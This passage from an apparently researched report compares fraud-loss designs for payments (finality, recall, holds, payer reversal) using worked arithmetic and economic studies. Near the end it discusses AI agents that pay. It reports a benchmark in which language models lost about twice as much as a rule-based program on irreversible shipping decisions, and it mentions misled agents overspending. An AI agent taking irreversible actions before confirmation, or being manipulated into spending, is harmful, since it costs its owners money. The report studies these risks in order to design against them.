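Refunds have no row because they don't change the total. If banks refunded every victim under immediate finality, thieves would still keep £380,000 and the banks would bear the loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoins in retail payments, notes that card networks also pass fraud losses on, mostly to merchants.

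A refund rule lowers C only if it leads someone to prevent fraud. If British-style liability cut successful thefts by 21%, the fall that Frontier Economics measured, thieves would keep about £80,000 less each month. In Britain, providers' extra costs were 60% to 77% of the savings from reduced fraud. At those ratios, the net gain here would be only £19,000 to £32,000 a month.

### Ten times as many attacks

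Suppose AI lets fraudsters launch 100,000 attacks a month, with the same success rate and average theft.

| Design | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate finality | Thieves still lose 5% | £3.8 million |
| Recall | Overloaded staff recover 10% instead of 30% | £3.62 million |
| Holds on payments to new payees | Holds still stop 60% | £1.65 million |
| Payer reversal | False claims stay level | £0.7 million |
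| Payer reversal | False claims also rise tenfold | £2.5 million |

If false claims rise *k*-fold, payer reversal costs £0.5 million plus £0.2 million × *k*. That is less than the £1.65 million cost of holds when *k* is below 5.75.

For an *n*-fold rise in attacks, the same arithmetic gives

k < 0.6n − 0.25

If false claims grow as fast as attacks, payer reversal therefore never has a lower expected loss than holds, however much fraud increases. There is some reason to expect false claims to grow more slowly, since a false claimant needs an account with a purchase on it, while a scammer needs only a way to contact people. But no published figures compare the two growth rates.

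### Changing the amount of fraud

The ranking also depends on how much money fraudsters manage to have sent to them before the system recovers any. Keeping the other invented values, the cheapest design changes like this:

| Sent to thieves per million honest payments | Cheapest design |
|---|---|
| Under £80,000 | Immediate finality |
| £80,000 to £100,000 | Recall |
| £100,000 to £833,000 | Holds on payments to new payees |
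| Over £833,000 | Payer reversal, if false claims stay at 0.1% |

Britain's losses appear to be well below the example's £400,000 per million payments. Frontier Economics' estimate that losses fell by 21%, or £73 million, implies that they were about £275 million a year after the refund rule. The official forecast of fraud alerts implied about 6.8 billion payments a year, so thieves get roughly £40,000 per million payments. Banks' existing controls already reduce that figure, so an unprotected system would lose more.

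With the invented costs, immediate finality would be the better design at £40,000. But the invented cost of holds is probably too high as well. British providers' extra spending on fraud prevention and refund handling comes to at most about 0.8p per payment, compared with 5p in the example. If holds cost 0.8p, they would be better than immediate finality once thieves were receiving about £15,000 per million payments.

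Payer reversal does much worse at Britain's level of fraud. At a rate of 0.1%, false claims alone would cost £200,000 per million payments, five times what thieves now get. Letting payers reverse ordinary bank transfers would therefore make sense in Britain only if fraud were far more common or false claims far rarer.

### Changing how much a hold stops

The estimate for holds assumes that staff keep up with ten times as many attacks. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar assumption in a simulation of Brazil's instant payment system. The simulation has about a million accounts and 36 million payments a month. Software scores each payment, and a rule then lets it through, refuses it or holds it for one of six analysts. A hold lasts up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If nobody has decided by then, the payment goes through, as Brazil's rules require.

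At the normal level of fraud, the three main rules stopped between 32% and 57% of the stolen money before it settled. With five times as much fraud and the same team, every rule stopped only 9% to 16%. Banks caught some of the rest later, in mule accounts, so thieves kept 37% to 59% of the money. But the simulation understates the thieves' share because it assumes that every bank applies the same rule to onward transfers.

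If these shares applied to the tenfold example, holds would keep between 9% and 63% of the money from thieves. They would cost £3.7 million at the low end and £1.5 million at the high end. Payer reversal with tenfold false claims would cost £2.5 million, so it is cheaper if holds keep less than about 39% of the money from thieves.

The simulation relies on assumptions about how long an analyst needs and how likely a decision is to be correct. The model reproduces Brazil's 2025 recovery rate to within a percentage point, but gives 11% for February to April 2026, when the actual rate was 14%. Zeimarani and colleagues didn't test whether a bigger team would cope with five times the fraud.

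They found that matching analysts' shifts to the daily pattern of payments, instead of spreading them evenly, cut the share of held payments that went through unreviewed from 52% to 2%, with no extra hours.

A designer also has to decide what happens when a hold expires without a decision. If the payment goes through, overloaded staff will release stolen money. Refusing it protects victims but blocks many honest customers. Under the rule that lost least to thieves, only about one in 16 held payments came from a victim. Payer reversal is less sensitive to overload, because the seller's money stays where it is while a dispute waits.

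Holds also work badly when the victim learns of the fraud late. A buyer whose £400 bicycle never arrives won't know after a day that they were defrauded. In the original example, payer reversal has a lower expected loss than holds whenever holds would keep less than 27.5% of the money from thieves. Holds are likely to fall below that threshold for purchases from fake shops.

### Which real figures are missing

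| Term | Best real figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A and p | About 34,700 successful scam payments a month in Britain | The number of attempts, which would show whether fraudsters are trying more often or succeeding more often |
| r for recalls | 9% on Pix in 2025 | Recovery by how quickly the victim reported |
| r for holds | None; 32% to 57% in PixSim | The separate effect of holds, because Britain measured its controls together |
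| f | 13% to 21% of chargebacks, by banks' and merchants' estimates | The share of all payments, and proof that the claims were false |
| d | At most 0.8p in extra provider costs in Britain | The cost to honest customers of waiting |

The share of stolen money that recalls recover matters most for systems with no other protection. In the original example, recalls beat immediate finality only if they keep more than 10% of the money from thieves, because handling them costs £20,000 a month. At the 9% that Pix achieved, recalls would cost slightly more than they saved. Zeimarani and colleagues project about 24% now that Brazil traces money through several accounts, which would reduce the cost of recalls to £324,000. Brazil's central bank has not yet published recovery rates that could test this projection.

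The invented 0.1% rate for false claims is high for ordinary sellers. A bank whose merchants reach Visa's 0.5% warning level would have a rate of about 0.1% if a fifth of the disputes were false. A payment system could estimate the rate better by fully investigating a random sample of disputes, including the small ones that sellers don't bother to contest.

### What economists' models of liability add

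The formula assumes that the numbers of attacks and honest payments are the same under every design. Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, also treat attacks as fixed but let the other parties respond. In their model, thieves intercept a fixed share of card payments, merchants choose how much to spend on detection, and the card network decides how much of each loss merchants must bear.

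When the network raises the merchants' share, those who still accept cards spend more on detection, but others stop accepting cards, so both *r* and *M* change. C omits the cost of payments that no longer happen, so the formula understates the cost of strict liability.

If customers bear none of the fraud losses, the split that earns the network the most is also the best one for society, provided that more spending on detection always catches more fraud. Creti and Verdier show that this doesn't hold if the network also invests in detection, or if merchants dislike risk. Small merchants probably dislike risk, so a card network's liability rules may not be the ones a regulator would choose.

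Attacks aren't fixed in practice either. Tyler Moore argues that criminals prefer frauds whose losses fall on individuals and small firms, because banks and technology platforms resist these frauds less. A system that adopts holds may therefore push some attacks elsewhere, in which case its own losses would fall by more than total losses. This may have happened in Britain, where scam payments sent abroad grew after the refund rule.

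Making one party pay for all losses can distort its security spending. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a software company whose customers can also protect themselves. In this model, a company that is liable for all the damage spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. Combining a minimum security standard with partial liability can correct this.

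For payments, that would mean combining Britain's compulsory cost-sharing with the European Union's required standard of fraud prevention. Lam's model matches this case only loosely, because it has one company and its customers rather than two banks that share a loss. Still, it suggests that the combination could improve on either approach alone.

The rules of proof can also raise *d*. Kim and Lee, in *Optimal Online Banking Security Configuration*, find that banks give customers too few security tools for their own devices under strict liability, and too many when the bank must prove that the customer was at fault, as in South Korea.

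An average also hides the risk that a few large claims will bankrupt a small provider. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) counted this risk, and the risk of careless customers, among the costs of compulsory refunds when it assessed the £85,000 cap. It expected about 90% of the money to remain eligible for a refund under the cap. Frontier Economics later found that the cap covered more than 95% of the value of qualifying claims, so victims lost less to the cap than expected.

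### Settlement speed between banks

Kahn and Roberds describe the choice of finality as a trade-off between its benefits and the cost of fraudulent or mistaken transfers. C includes only the costs. Leaving out the benefits matters little for a £400 purchase, but it matters more for payments between banks, where the main benefit of finality is that one bank's failure doesn't spread to the others.

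Capponi and Chang (2026), in *Settlement Speed and Financial Stability*, model how this depends on the time banks take to settle. Waiting longer lets banks cancel out more of what they owe one another and gives them time to find cash, but it also gives a bank more time to fail before it pays. Faster settlement therefore makes crises rarer but more severe, because banks have larger debts outstanding and less cash left.

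Whether faster settlement helps depends on who owes whom. It can leave everyone better off if each bank owes only the next one in a ring, but worse off if every bank owes every other. Slower settlement becomes more attractive when cash is scarce. Netting can save a lot of cash. An American clearing house uses it to reduce about $2 trillion of daily securities trades to about $35 billion of payments. Capponi and Chang also cite evidence that Brazilian banks held more cash and similar assets after Pix began.

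The settlement speed that best limits bank failures may not be the delay that best catches fraud. Britain's Faster Payments already separates customer payments from interbank settlement, so customers get their money within seconds and the banks settle later. A designer can hold a suspicious customer payment before it enters the system and choose the timing of interbank settlement on other grounds.

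Large customer payments also justify more checking per payment. Frontier Economics reports that fewer than 200 scams went through Britain's CHAPS system in 2025, with losses of £17.6 million. That is an average of more than £88,000 per scam, compared with about £1,000 on Faster Payments. A phone call to confirm a new supplier's account details costs little by comparison.

### Payments by AI agents

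Software agents already make very small final payments. With x402, a protocol for paying inside a web request, an agent signs a stablecoin payment and receives data or a computation in reply. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, argue that this suits small metered purchases but not a hotel room or a plumber's visit, which cost more and which buyers often cancel. All three work for XDC AI, which runs the reference version of the paper's design.

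This design holds the buyer's money in a smart contract until the seller delivers. The seller then collects it, but the buyer can still get a refund within a fixed period after that. To ensure there is money for refunds, the operator can hold back part of a seller's takings or limit how much the seller may owe in possible refunds. If the seller never collects, the buyer can take the money back when the hold expires.

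Suppose the hold on the buyer's money expires at 6 p.m. and a payment can take two minutes to reach the blockchain and become final. The seller must stop issuing tickets at 5.58, or a buyer could receive a ticket and then reclaim the money.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not yet tested the design in use, and it depends on an operator to decide when the seller has delivered. *TessPay* (2026) proposes releasing the money only on cryptographic proof that an agent completed its task. This could work when the task is a computation, but when an agent buys a bicycle, the proof of delivery is still a statement from the courier or seller.

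Escrow also pools money in one place. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an agent marketplace in which every job settles through a single escrow contract. A thief who found a flaw in that contract could steal from every buyer with an open order, so the contract needs the same withdrawal caps as any other pool.

Agents on the seller's side have to decide whether a payment is final before they ship. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) tested this decision with 321 simulated orders in which the payment processor, the bank and the seller's records temporarily disagreed. A strategy that shipped at the first sign of payment got 65.7% of the cases right, the second-best accuracy among strategies without inside information. But it lost the most money on pairs of orders that looked identical and turned out differently.

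A program that waited for an authoritative check to confirm the outcome before taking any irreversible action got 85.4% right and lost about $31 per order. Nearly all of that loss came from orders where the outcome arrived after the shipping deadline. In a smaller test, language models were as accurate as this program but lost about twice as much. A payment system that serves agents should therefore give them one reliable signal that a payment is final, and sellers should enforce the wait in ordinary code instead of relying on the model to wait.

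### Recommended designs

The average loss is a poor guide for pools of customers' money. A 1% chance of a $500 million theft costs $5 million on average, but the theft would destroy the business. The designer should also limit the worst case, for example with a withdrawal cap.

Splitting the pool is another way to do this. *Eggs in One Basket*, by Kahn, Rivadeneyra and Wong, weighs the risk of losing one large balance against the cost of protecting the passwords to many small ones. Ten pools of $50 million limit the damage from one stolen key, but if they all run the same code, a single flaw exposes all ten.

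The last column of the table gives the condition that would change each recommendation.

| Payment | Recommended design | Reasons | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interbank transfers | Final at settlement, with fraud checks before the order enters and any return sent as a new payment | Reversals could spread a bank's failure, and the sums justify checking each new payee | Cash becomes scarce, which favours slower settlement but not reversal |
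| Transfers to new payees | Name checks and holds on the riskiest payments, then finality; providers share the cost of refunds, with traced recalls as a backup | Thieves empty accounts within minutes, so stopping the payment works better than chasing it | Staff can no longer review held payments in time |
| Online purchases | Payer reversal, with risky sellers' takings held back and limits on repeat claims | Buyers can't check an unknown seller and may learn of the fraud only after weeks | False claims grow more than about 0.6 times as fast as attacks |
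| Smart-contract withdrawals | An hourly cap, a key that can only pause, and a timelock on raising the cap; final once the money leaves | One flaw can empty the pool in a single transaction, and little usually comes back | Customers need to withdraw faster than the cap allows |
| Payments by AI agents | Final payment under a spending limit for small metered purchases; for larger ones, a hold until delivery and then a refund window | Small payments limit each loss, while a misled agent can spend a lot before its owner notices | Attackers can trigger so many small payments that the spending limit no longer protects the owner |
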